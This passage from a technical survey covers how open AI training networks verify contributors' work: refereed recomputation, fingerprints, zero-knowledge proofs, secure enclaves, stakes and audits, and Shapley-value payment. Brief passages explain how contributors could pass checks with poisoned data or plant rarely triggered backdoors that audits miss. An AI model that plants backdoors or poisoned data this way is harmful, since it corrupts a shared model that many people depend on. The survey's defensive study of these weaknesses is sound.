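- The contributors claim to have performed different operations. The referee compares both with the specification of the model.
- They claim to have used different inputs. The referee traces the input back to the checkpoint or the earlier operation that it came from. Both contributors have already agreed on that source, so only one of the two inputs can match it.
- They agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. The referee obtains the inputs from either contributor and performs the operation itself.

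Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a very large matrix multiplication into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. A blockchain program could therefore be the referee in principle, although Arun and colleagues left this for future work. One obstacle is that the Ethereum blockchain has no built-in arithmetic for numbers with fractional parts.

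Doing every job twice at least doubles the computation required. With the 67 per cent slowdown of the best training result in the table, the total is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training. This is a lot for a network meant to pool scarce computation, but a cryptographic proof of the same work would take thousands of times more.

Disputes also take time. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result remains provisional until the period for challenging it has ended. Covenant-72B's 70-second exchange would have left a referee little time, so a bad update could have entered the shared model before the referee ruled. A network could leave both disputed updates out of the round and settle the dispute later, but it would then lose the honest contributor's work too.

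### When one party owns both contributors

Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one contributor is honest, which is a much weaker condition than an honest majority. One honest contributor would prevail against nine dishonest ones, because the referee settles each dispute by calculation rather than by counting votes.

But the guarantee fails if nobody on the job is honest. If the contributors submit different wrong results, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining one's result. If they all submit the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the result is accepted without the referee checking it. Someone who controls every account on the job will naturally submit the same result from each, and can make it up without doing any of the work.

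Choosing the contributors at random makes this harder to arrange. An attacker with two of 20 accounts would own both members of a random pair in only about one case in 190, but an attacker with 11, the majority from the earlier cost estimate, would own both in 29 per cent of cases. Assigning three contributors to each job would cut that to 14 per cent, but the network would do every job three times. Refereed delegation therefore protects a network well against a few cheats but much less well against an attacker who has bought a majority of accounts.

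Even two honest owners may not be independent. Arun and colleagues warn that contributors who rent machines in the same data centre may suffer the same fault. A lazy contributor could also copy its partner's hash. VeriLLM prevents this by making both contributors commit to their answers before either reveals one.

### Looser comparisons and fingerprints

Nous Research tried a range check for Psyche that only requires duplicated results to be close, so contributors can use whatever chips they have at full speed, without RepOps or rounding logs. But the range has the same weakness as δ, and without exact hashes a referee cannot trace a disagreement to one operation.

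Approximate comparison works better for inference, which means running a model to produce text. Inference is part of training when contributors use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from those that score well. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the whole answer can process all the tokens at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking an answer this way takes about 1 per cent as much work as writing it. Their formula sets this ratio equal to the prompt's share of the total text, so the estimate assumes an answer about 99 times as long as the prompt. In ordinary training, the contributor already processes whole texts at once, so a verifier has to do the same amount of work.

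A method called TOPLOC reduces the data the verifier needs for this comparison. According to Wang and colleagues, the contributor takes the 128 largest activations (values the model calculates internally) from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier runs the same text through the model and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. The contributor therefore sends about a thousandth of the data, but a trusted party must still run the model again.

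*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies fingerprints to training itself. After every step, a program on the trainer's machine multiplies the model's parameters by a fixed set of random vectors, hashes the result, and adds the hash to a chain in which every entry depends on the one before. The program also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the trainer followed the declared procedure. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent, far less than doing everything twice.

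The saving comes from letting the trainer's own machine do the checking. The practical version depends on the trainer being unable to forge, alter or extract a deliberately obscured piece of the checking software. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers who want to certify their results, the use Liu and Sharma have in mind. It is much harder to accept in an open network, where a stranger fully controls the machine and earns money by defeating the check.

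### The cost of a fixed recipe

To compare results exactly, the network has to prescribe the starting parameters, the data and their order, the training algorithm, the batch size and, with RepOps, even the order of the additions. A contributor who finds a better learning rate or writes a faster matrix multiplication will get a different result. Verde's referee would trace the difference to the first departure from the prescribed computation and reject the update, even if it improved the model more than the prescribed update would have.

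Contributors to such a network have no reason to look for better ways of training, so the network lacks the competition over training methods that Lidin and colleagues wanted. A contributor with better hardware can still finish sooner and take on another job.

A network could instead let contributors declare their own recipes and check that they followed them. Proof-of-learning already allows this, since the trainer's log includes the training settings, which let Fang and colleagues declare a learning rate of almost zero. Exact comparison would stop that forgery, but a lazy contributor could still declare a recipe that involves hardly any work, follow it faithfully and pass. To distinguish such a recipe from one that improves the model, the network has to measure the update's effect.

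## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Checking training by repeating it requires a second machine, whose owner may be the original contributor under another name. A contributor could instead submit its work with either a cryptographic proof, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer, or a signed report from a chip designed to stop its owner from tampering with the training software. Proofs require less trust, but generating one for a large model takes far more computation than the training itself. Secure chips add much less computation, but an owner with the right equipment can break into them.

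### What a training proof covers

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof of training as a way to show that someone trained a committed model correctly on a committed dataset. In an open network, the contributor would publish hashes of the shared model it started from, its training data and its new parameters, then prove that running the prescribed algorithm on that data turns the old parameters into the new ones.

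A cryptographic proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the model or the data beyond the truth of the claim it proves. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator without disclosing its model needs this secrecy. Under Gauntlet, every contributor can download the others' updates, so an open network would benefit more from the proofs being short and quick to check, even when the computation was long.

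### From a training step to equations

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and makes its prediction by multiplying w by the input x. The parameter starts at 3, the training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 10, and the learning rate is 0.05. If the loss is the square of the error, one training step consists of four equations:

- prediction: p = w × x = 6
- error: e = p − 10 = −4
- gradient: g = 2 × e × x = −16
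- new parameter: w′ = w − 0.05 × g = 3.8

These equations are the constraints that the contributor's numbers must satisfy. A contributor who skips the work and reports 3.9 violates the last one. Changing the gradient to −18 would repair the last equation but violate the third. Each repair violates an earlier equation, until the only values left to change are the starting parameter and the training example, which the contributor has already committed to. Proof systems use whole numbers, so the contributor would write 3.8 as 380 hundredths and add constraints to show that it rounded correctly.

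*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. Most of a training step consists of matrix multiplications, which need only additions and multiplications like those above. Other functions, such as exponentials, do not reduce to a few simple equations, so the contributor shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct answers. A single table covering every possible input would be too large, so *zkLoRA* splits the input of an exponential into five digits, looks up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries and multiplies the results. This works because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

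The contributor encodes its numbers as polynomials and commits to them. The verifier then compares the polynomials at a random point, so it doesn't have to check billions of equations one by one. Two different straight lines, for example, meet at most once. If the verifier picks one of 101 possible points at random, the chance that it mistakes one line for the other is at most 1 in 101. Liao and colleagues use a range of about 2^254 values, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. A procedure called sumcheck takes 30 rounds to reduce a claim about a sum of a billion terms to a claim about one random point. Thirty binary digits are enough to number the terms, and each round eliminates one digit.

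The contributor's job is much harder because it has to train, keep the intermediate values, commit to them, and then calculate with 254-bit numbers on a chip that is fastest with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

### What proofs cost

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen, their system for proving training steps, on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. Kaizen merges the proofs of successive steps, so checking a thousand steps takes no longer than checking one, but proving them would take more than ten days.

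Later systems handled larger models mainly by proving less. Liao and colleagues prove only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also covers only this kind of fine-tuning and reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step at 2,048 tokens. Its whole-number arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3 per cent. The reported speeds need independent confirmation, especially because the paper has long passages on Wi-Fi sensing, which has little to do with fine-tuning.

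*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) verifies the finished model's performance rather than the training steps. The trainer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the trainer learns the texts only after committing, it cannot tune the model to them. The computation required does not depend on how long the training lasted, but the proof gives no evidence of how the trainer obtained the model.

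| System | Parameters | What the trainer proves | Proving | Committing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million | Full training step, 16 images | 882 s | 218 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | Loss on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 138–206 s | 0.4 s |
| zkLoRA | 3 billion | LoRA step, one text | 122 s | 156 s | 1.9 s |
| zkLoRA | 13 billion | LoRA step, one text | 249 s | 554 s | 3.7 s |
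| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Loss on 512 tokens | 131 s | about 30 min | under 0.5 s |

Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times for zkLLMPoT by timing the separate operations on artificial data and adding up the results, rather than by timing complete proofs. The half hour for committing to the largest model follows from their rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

An average contributor to Covenant-72B processed about 12 million tokens in each 20-minute round, or roughly 5,800 batches of 2,048 tokens. Proving one round's work would take about 27 hours even at the faster of the two speeds that Akgül and colleagues report, and these contributors were training the whole model rather than a few small matrices.

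A proof of the loss is less useful in an open network than in an audit of a secret model, because validators have the parameters and can measure the loss themselves. Validators could perhaps use such proofs to show that they had scored honestly. But the shared model changes every round, so they would have to commit to it anew each round, which would take a single GPU more than two hours for 72 billion parameters.

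### The case for proving frontier training

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They blame the method: existing systems try to prove every operation, and they do so in arithmetic that GPUs don't use. Their alternative is to prove random samples of the calculation that the GPU actually performed:

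1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting parameters.
2. At every training step, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and the developer publishes the hashes.
3. A device that the auditor trusts hashes the traffic between the developer's machines.
4. The auditor chooses a step and some random entries. The developer repeats the step from saved parameters and proves that these entries match the published hashes and follow from one another.

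The auditor would normally check 4,605 entries of each matrix product. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − f)^4605. That chance is about 1 in 10^20 if 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, 1 per cent if 0.1 per cent are wrong, and 63 per cent if 0.01 per cent are wrong. The method is therefore much better at catching a developer who skips work than a saboteur who alters a few numbers.

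Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. Proving the samples for one complete step would involve about 26 trillion constraints. They assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, so 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours, and the proof would cost about $14,000. In their example, the auditor does this for only ten of 100,000 steps and adds about 10,600 smaller checks, for a total of $326,000, or a third of one per cent of a $100 million training budget. The developer would also lose 2 to 10 per cent of that budget during training, mainly because GPUs run more slowly when they have to produce identical results every time.

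Peigné and colleagues measured this slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, but most of the other overheads are projections. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Nobody has yet proved the gradient calculation of a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, and the researchers warn that an obstacle there could force them to redesign the protocol. They think a prototype could be ready in about 36 months. One of the three says in a Manifund funding request, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, that if the research fails, the most likely reason is that the secure protocols are too expensive or the affordable ones are open to attack.

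The plan would also be hard to transfer to an open network. Without the traffic monitor, a developer could invent a consistent record of training that never took place. But the monitor covers only traffic between machines, and a contributor with eight chips in one server can train for a whole round without producing any. Honest contributors could also fail a check because chips occasionally make silent errors, at a rate Peigné and colleagues put at one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Eight chips running for the 81 days of Covenant-72B would total about 15,600 GPU-hours, enough for one or two errors at the higher rate.

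### Checks on the contributor's own machine

*Training Witnesses* describes a checking program that runs on the trainer's own machine. In Liu and Sharma's tests, it repeated about 1 per cent of the training steps. At that rate, if it selects steps independently, it has a 63 per cent chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 100 steps and a more than 99 per cent chance if the trainer falsifies 500. It has only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single false step. The resulting record also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data.

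Liu and Sharma attacked their own fingerprinting method by trying to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, but they could not meaningfully change the model's behaviour without detection. The checking program is an easier target. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer has only an ordinary user's powers, but a contributor who owns the machine can also replace its operating system. They describe a version that protects the program with cryptographic proofs instead, but it would bring back some of the overhead of proving.

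A secure enclave protects such a program with hardware. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and shuts out the operating system, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change what runs inside. Some recent data-centre GPUs have a similar mode. A network can check the program from a distance through remote attestation:

1. The network sends the chip a new random number, so that the contributor cannot reuse an old report.
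2. The chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs the hash and the number with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer.
3. The network checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved training program.
4. After training, the program signs the update inside the enclave, so that the contributor cannot substitute another.

With secure hardware, nobody has to repeat the training or prove each operation. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that leave the protected chip. The slowdown is usually small when a GPU works mostly from its own memory, but it can be considerable when several GPUs keep exchanging data. Akgül and colleagues object that enclaves alone cannot establish which data a trainer used. But the approved program could hash the data as it reads them and include the hash in the signed result.

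In 2025, several academic groups broke into enclaves on widely used server processors. They placed inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory and observed or manipulated the encrypted traffic. Some recovered signing keys, which let an attacker produce a valid report for a program that never ran in an enclave. This can also undermine GPU attestation, because the network often relies on the processor's enclave to confirm that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work. The manufacturers answered that they had not designed enclaves to withstand such physical attacks.

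Leaving physical attacks out of an enclave's security guarantees is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose data sit in a locked building run by a company with a reputation to lose. In an open network, the person with physical access is the contributor whose work needs checking. The contributor can take the machine apart at home and work on it for months, and could then use a stolen key to earn tokens every round without doing any training, until someone noticed and the manufacturer revoked the key. The network could accept only enclaves in data centres that keep their customers away from the hardware, but it would need a whitelist of data centres and would exclude everyone who trains on their own machine.

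Relying on enclaves also means relying on the few companies that make them, which Peigné and colleagues consider a serious weakness for international agreements. *Sable* (2026) points out, in a discussion of inference, that a cryptographic proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and that anyone can check it at any later time. But if someone steals an enclave's key, nobody can be sure which of the enclave's earlier reports were genuine.

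### Faithful training on harmful data

Proofs and enclaves, like repeated training, cannot show that the training data were harmless, so a contributor who chooses its own data can pass verification with a poisoned dataset. The network can prevent this by assigning the data and requiring their hash in the proof, but the assigned data must then be checked for poisoning. Peigné and colleagues propose an additional proof, based on a sample of the data, that a public filter would flag no more than a certain share of the dataset. An attacker could run the same filter in advance and keep only the poisoned texts that pass.

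## Deposits, penalties and random audits

Repeating or proving every contributor's work takes too much computation for most open networks. A network can instead check a small random share of the work and make the penalty for cheating larger than what a contributor saves by cheating. Each contributor deposits a stake before starting work. The network then audits the contributor by repeating a randomly chosen piece of that work. If the contributor fails the audit, the network withholds its pay and slashes some or all of the stake.

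### When cheating does not pay

Suppose that a contributor earns a reward r for a job, can save g by not doing the work, and has deposited a stake S. The network audits the job and catches any cheating with probability p. A cheater always saves g but loses both the reward and the stake if the network catches it, so cheating does not pay when

p(r + S) > g

If r is $10, g is $8 and S is $90, a cheater could lose $100, so p must exceed 8 per cent. Without the stake, the cheater could lose only the $10 reward, and p would have to exceed 80 per cent. A stake of $790 would lower the threshold to 1 per cent.

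A cheater will probably get away with it once, but the chance of getting away with it k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. When p is 8 per cent, this is 43 per cent for ten jobs and 1.5 per cent for 50. A persistent cheater lasts 12.5 jobs on average, including the one on which it is caught. By then it has saved an average of 12.5 × $8 = $100, which equals what it then loses.

An audit does not have to repeat the whole job. Suppose a job has 200 training steps that cost four cents each, and the network repeats one random step in 8 per cent of jobs. A worker who skips all 200 steps saves $8 and has an 8 per cent risk of losing $100, an average loss of $8. A worker who skips one step saves four cents and has a 0.04 per cent risk of losing $100, an average loss of four cents. Both break even, so slightly more frequent audits would deter both, while the network would still repeat only about 0.04 per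 cent of the work.

### Choosing what to audit

The contributor must not know in advance which steps the auditor will check. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe an audit of outsourced fine-tuning in which the contributor hashes its record of every step and then seals the whole history. A public source of random numbers determines the sample only after the history is sealed.

An auditor who checks ten of 200 steps has a 5 per cent chance of catching a bad step if there is only one, 23 per cent if there are five and 41 per cent if there are ten. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 180. To check a step, the auditor also has to repeat the steps between it and the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every five steps, ten checks require repeating about 28 steps.

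Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by assigning four-fifths of the checks to the 15 per cent of steps with the most unusual losses and parameter changes. In a run of 100 steps with five bad ones, purely random sampling needed 37 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. Targeted sampling needed 12 when two of the bad steps looked unusual, which cut the audit time by 49 per cent. When none of the bad steps looked unusual, it needed 46 checks and took 38 per cent longer than random sampling.

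In Xia and colleagues' tests on a larger model, 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate looked unusual, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates did. Targeting unusual steps therefore works badly against the lazy contributor, who is the most likely kind of cheat. They also chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were bad, so a real auditor would save less.

*Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026) proposes random audits for open training. Liu and Sharma object that the checkpoints and repeated steps put a heavy load on both trainer and verifier. In their comparison on a model with 100 million parameters, their own fingerprints were much faster than the audits. But unlike the fingerprints, the audits do not depend on a program running on the trainer's machine.

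### When an honest contributor fails

Audits sometimes fail honest work. Suppose audits always catch cheating, so p is the share of jobs audited, and wrongly fail an honest contributor with probability q. The contributor then loses pq(r + S) per job on average. If the network audits 10 per cent of jobs and q is 1 per cent, the average loss is ten cents, a twentieth of the $2 profit the contributor makes if the work costs it $8. If q is 20 per cent, the average loss equals the whole profit.

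A larger stake does not increase this average loss if the network reduces its audits to match. At the lowest p that deters cheating, p(r + S) equals g, so false alarms cost an average of q × g whatever the stake. But with a stake of $790, each wrongful penalty is $800 instead of $100, and a hobbyist is less able than a company to absorb a rare, large loss. The chance of such a loss also grows with the length of the run. In a run of 5,500 rounds, about the length of Covenant-72B's, a contributor audited in a tenth of the rounds has a 42 per cent chance of at least one wrongful penalty, even if q is 0.1 per cent.

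False alarms come mainly from rounding differences between honest GPUs. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *OVIG* by running the same training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They set a limit based on the largest differences between gradients, then tested it on 3,000 later steps of honest training for each of four models. The limit rejected at most 0.43 per cent of the steps.

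For actual use, they tripled the limit. It then rejected no honest work in nine combinations of three GPUs, but rejected 1.1 per cent when they reused a limit from one dataset on another. Even the wider limit caught every shortcut they tested, including dropped data and lower-precision arithmetic. They also designed an attack to stay within the limit, but it failed to produce the intended behaviour.

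The owner of a GPU that was not in the calibration doesn't know the GPU's q and has to risk a stake to find out. Numerical disagreement therefore makes joining riskier, especially for people with unusual hardware. The fixed-order arithmetic of Arun and colleagues would remove the disagreement, but even their smallest slowdown in training, 67 per cent, would add more than $5 to an $8 job. A q of 1 per cent costs eight cents at the lowest deterrent audit rate, so tolerating a few false alarms is a much cheaper way to deter laziness. Exact arithmetic is easier to justify against saboteurs, who can exploit any tolerance.

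### Why checkers stop checking

Someone also has to pay the auditors. Suppose a check costs an auditor $1 and the network pays a bounty of $45, half of the confiscated stake, for each fraud discovered. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one job in 45 is fraudulent. If all contributors are honest, auditors earn nothing and stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

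Contributors and checkers can settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Here, contributors would cheat on about 2.2 per cent of jobs and checkers would check 8 per cent. With less cheating, checking would lose money, and with less checking, cheating would be profitable. A bounty can therefore keep fraud rare but cannot eliminate it.

*Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) argues that a bounty from slashed stakes can sustain an equilibrium in which at least one party keeps checking validators. It shows that if a validator has already reported a wrong result, a successful challenge would earn enough to be worthwhile. But a challenger has to pay for the check before it knows whether the result is wrong. EXO Labs' *Edge-Verified Machine Learning*, which promotes a rival method, adds that a larger bounty helps only if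 it persuades several validators to repeat every computation, which makes checking more expensive.

If the network pays a fixed fee for each check, a checker can collect it by reporting "pass" without running the check. When nearly all contributors are honest, that report will nearly always be right. The network therefore needs evidence that the checker did its work, just as it needed evidence from the contributor.

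### Making honest checking pay

One way to obtain this evidence is to plant errors. In Truebit, a protocol by Teutsch and Reitwießner for checking computations on behalf of blockchain programs, the network occasionally forces a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. If one job in 50 contains a planted error and the jackpot is $60, a check that costs $1 earns $1.20 on average, so checking is profitable even if nobody cheats. But if two checkers share the jackpot, each earns an average of only 60 cents per check, so this jackpot can support only one checker per job. Checkers must also be unable to recognise planted errors without doing the check, and contributors must not be able to tip off a friend.

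The network would have to keep a deliberately wrong update out of the model and replace the lost work. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao et al., 2024) avoids this with a "capture-the-flag" protocol, in which the planted errors are harmless deviations from the prescribed training and the verifier earns a reward for finding them. The protocol is meant to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible, so it doesn't require an unforgeable training log, which is still an unsolved problem. However, it offers no protection against someone willing to lose money.

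*Proof of Sampling* (2024) pays checkers for repeating the work rather than for catching cheaters. One participant does a job, and with a set probability the network randomly selects others to do the same job independently. If the results agree, everyone earns a reward; if not, whoever was wrong loses its stake. When all the others are honest, a participant who makes up an answer will contradict them, so its best choice is to do the work. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, provided everyone acts rationally. The protocol's machine learning version covers only inference, and EXO Labs objects that requiring participants to deposit capital creates a high barrier to entry.

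Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for cases in which nobody knows the right answer. One version pays two checkers based on how often they agree on the same job, minus how often their reports on different jobs agree. The subtraction means they earn nothing by always reporting "pass", because they then agree 100 per cent of the time in both cases. If 2 per cent of jobs are fraudulent, honest checkers agree on every shared job but on only about 96 per cent of pairs of different jobs. A payment of $26 multiplied by this difference of 4 percentage points would just cover a $1 check. However, if fraud disappears, honest checkers also report "pass" every time, so the difference falls to zero and the dilemma returns.

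To avoid this, verifiers must report something that varies even when everyone is honest. In *VeriLLM*, Wang and colleagues require verifiers to submit randomly selected values from inside the model along with their verdicts. These values differ for every text, and a verifier can obtain them only by running the model. Commitments stop verifiers from copying one another, and a blockchain program compares the values, allowing for rounding. Machines also can't tell whether a job is new work or a check, so they can't be careful with one and careless with the other.

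A participant who disputes a verdict can appeal once to a new random group of verifiers. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes honest voting the only Nash equilibrium, because a false verdict would probably be overturned on appeal. The argument holds only if most verifiers in the whole network are honest, and an attacker with enough fake accounts could outnumber the honest ones.

By one estimate, checking an answer takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed to produce it, so a network could check every answer with less computation than it would need to repeat 2 per cent of them. But that estimate applies only to inference. In ordinary training, auditing 10 per cent of complete jobs takes about 10 per cent of the original computation. Inference checks are more useful for reinforcement learning networks such as the one in Templar Research's *grail-v0*.

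### Where deterrence breaks down

A cheater who would lose $100 can bribe the auditor with up to that amount, and so can outbid a $45 bounty for reporting the fraud. If the bounty were the full $90 stake, the cheater could have an accomplice report the fraud first and recover the stake. The network can make bribery harder by selecting several auditors at random. But if 30 per cent of all auditors are corrupt, they will be the majority in about 16 per cent of groups of five.

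Proofs that honesty is more profitable than cheating usually exclude collusion. Xia and colleagues leave it out of their threat model, and Su and colleagues assume that most members of the auditing committee are honest. *SettleFL* (2026), a federated learning payment protocol with challenges and slashing, derives a Nash equilibrium by treating each participant separately, on the grounds that participants interact only with the server that combines their updates. In such an equilibrium, nobody gains by cheating alone, but this does not rule out gains for someone who owns two accounts and changes the behaviour of both.

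A stake in the network's own token also becomes a weaker deterrent when the token's price falls. If the network audits 10 per cent of jobs and pay is fixed at $10, the stake must be worth more than $70, so a 22 per cent fall in price would eliminate the original $90 stake's safety margin. The network could demand more tokens after a fall, but that would drive out honest contributors whose earlier deposits had just lost value. Successful sabotage could itself cause the price to collapse, and the attacker's stake would then have lost much of its value by the time the network confiscated it.

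If contributors can withdraw their stakes before an audit finishes, a cheater can do so before being penalized. Locking the stake until the challenge period ends prevents this, but a backdoor may not be discovered until months later.

One stake may also have to cover many jobs at once. Suppose a contributor cheats on 20 jobs before any audit results arrive, and the network audits each job with a probability of 10 per cent. The cheater saves $160. It has an 88 per cent chance of losing its $90 stake, for an average loss of $79, and it loses another $20 on average in withheld rewards. The cheater still gains about $61 on average, even though the stake is large enough to deter cheating on a single job. The network has to require a larger stake as unaudited work accumulates or finish its audits sooner.

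The saboteur poses the hardest problem because its gain comes from outside the network. Su and colleagues include this gain, V, in their condition for honest work:

(p − f)(r + S) > g + (1 − p)V

f is the chance that an honest contributor is penalised by mistake on a job. V is multiplied by 1 − p because the saboteur gains it only if the sabotage escapes detection. With p at 10 per cent, f at 0.1 per cent and the same reward and saving as before, an outside gain of $1,000 raises the necessary stake from about $71 to about $9,200. Only a stake of about $9 million would deter a trader who expects to make $1 million from a fall in the token's price. The network cannot observe V, so it would have to require this stake from everyone.

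Deterrence is harder if the attack needs only one bad step. An audit of ten steps out of 200 finds that step only 5 per cent of the time, so the stake would have to be at least 19 times the attacker's outside gain. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* that outside trainers can plant backdoors with rare triggers that standard audits miss, while repeating all the training would defeat the purpose of delegating it. Slashing also does not repair the model. If the bad update has already entered it, the network has to return to an earlier checkpoint or remove the damage another way.

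### What live networks take away

Live training networks punish contributors mainly through pay and access. Lidin and colleagues' Gauntlet lowers pay for bad work, and Pluralis Research could bar an account from Agora. Validators on Bittensor do have stakes, but a validator's stake also determines its influence under Yuma Consensus, the rule that combines validators' scores.

Slashing of training contributors appears mainly in designs such as OVIG and SettleFL. Documented cases of a live training network confiscating a contributor's stake are hard to find, so there is little practical evidence of how often such penalties would fall on honest contributors or whether they would deter dishonest ones.

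Future pay can partly replace a stake if the network expels cheaters. A contributor who makes $2 profit per job and expects to do another 45 jobs has $90 to lose. At Covenant-72B's pace of one round about every 21 minutes, earning that $90 would take about 16 hours. But an expelled cheater who can return under another name loses only what it costs to return. If a new account costs $5 and immediately earns full pay, the effective stake is $5, and the network would have to catch more than 53 per cent of cheating to deter it. Withholding future pay is therefore a strong penalty only where new accounts are expensive or have to work for a long time before they earn as much as established ones.

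## Measuring what each contributor added to the model

An auditor has to know what honest work would have produced. If contributors may choose their own training methods, the auditor can't know this, so the network has to pay for results instead. It must then work out how much of the model's improvement came from each contributor.

Measuring what each contributor added is difficult because contributions interact. Two updates that each lower the loss by 6 points may lower it by only 9 together, because their improvements partly overlap. A network that paid for each update separately would pay for 12 points when the model had gained 9.

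### Three measures

Let v(S) be the fall in loss when the network applies only the updates from a group S, and let N be the group of all n contributors. Researchers commonly measure the contribution of one member, i, in three ways:

- Standalone gain is the fall in loss from i's update alone, v({i}).
- Leave-one-out is the gain that the network would lose without i, v(N) − v(N without i).
- The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average gain that i adds when the contributors join in a random order.

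The formula for the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of members in the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly those members come before i in a random order.

Suppose that A and B submit the same update and C submits a different one. Each update alone lowers the loss by 6 points. A and B together still lower it by 6, because the network applies identical updates only once. C together with A, B or both lowers it by 9. Three contributors can join in six orders:

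| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The three measures divide the gain of 9 points very differently:

| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone gain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
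| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 9 |

Standalone gain counts the duplicated update twice. Leave-one-out gives A and B no credit because removing either one alone loses nothing, although removing both would lose 3 points. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar reject leave-one-out for this reason in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018).

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions, known as the Shapley axioms:

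- Balance: the values add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
- Zero element: a contributor who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the network adds up the gains on two texts, each contributor's value is the sum of its values on the two texts.

The other two measures fail only the balance condition. A network could scale their scores to fit its budget, but the scaled scores would no longer satisfy additivity.

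### Copying for profit

None of the axioms depends on who owns the accounts. If only A and C take part, each has a Shapley value of 4.5. If A opens account B and submits the same update again, its total rises to 5 and C's value falls to 4, although the model is no better. With nine identical accounts, A would receive 5.7. Its total could never exceed 6, because C always adds at least 3 points that nobody else can supply.

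Copying pays even better when all sellers offer the same data. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, two such sellers each receive half of the money, but if one lists its data twice, it receives two thirds.

Stealing another contributor's update is even more profitable than copying one's own. If C opens account B and copies A's update, C receives 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points instead of 4.5, while A falls to 2.5. Leave-one-out would deter A from copying its own update, because both of its accounts would score zero. But C could then copy A's update from a throwaway account, which would reduce A's score to zero and leave C with all the pay.

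Agarwal and colleagues propose a remedy for self-copying. They multiply each Shapley value by a penalty for resemblance to other sellers:

payment = φ(i) × e^(−λ × sum of i's similarities to the others)

The similarity is 1 for exact copies and 0 for unrelated data. With λ = ln 2, the recommended value, each exact copy halves the payment. If A's and C's updates have a similarity of 0, A's two accounts now receive 1.25 points each. By copying itself, A now earns 2.5 points in total instead of the 4.5 it would have earned honestly.

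The remedy gives up balance, because the network pays out only 6.5 of the 9 points and has to withhold the rest. It also underpays A and B if they are two honest people who happened to produce the same update. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule for anonymous sellers can both pay out the whole gain and remove the profit from copying. If three accounts offer identical data, a rule that pays out everything and treats them alike must give each a third. Someone who owns two of the accounts then receives two thirds, but would have received half with only one account.

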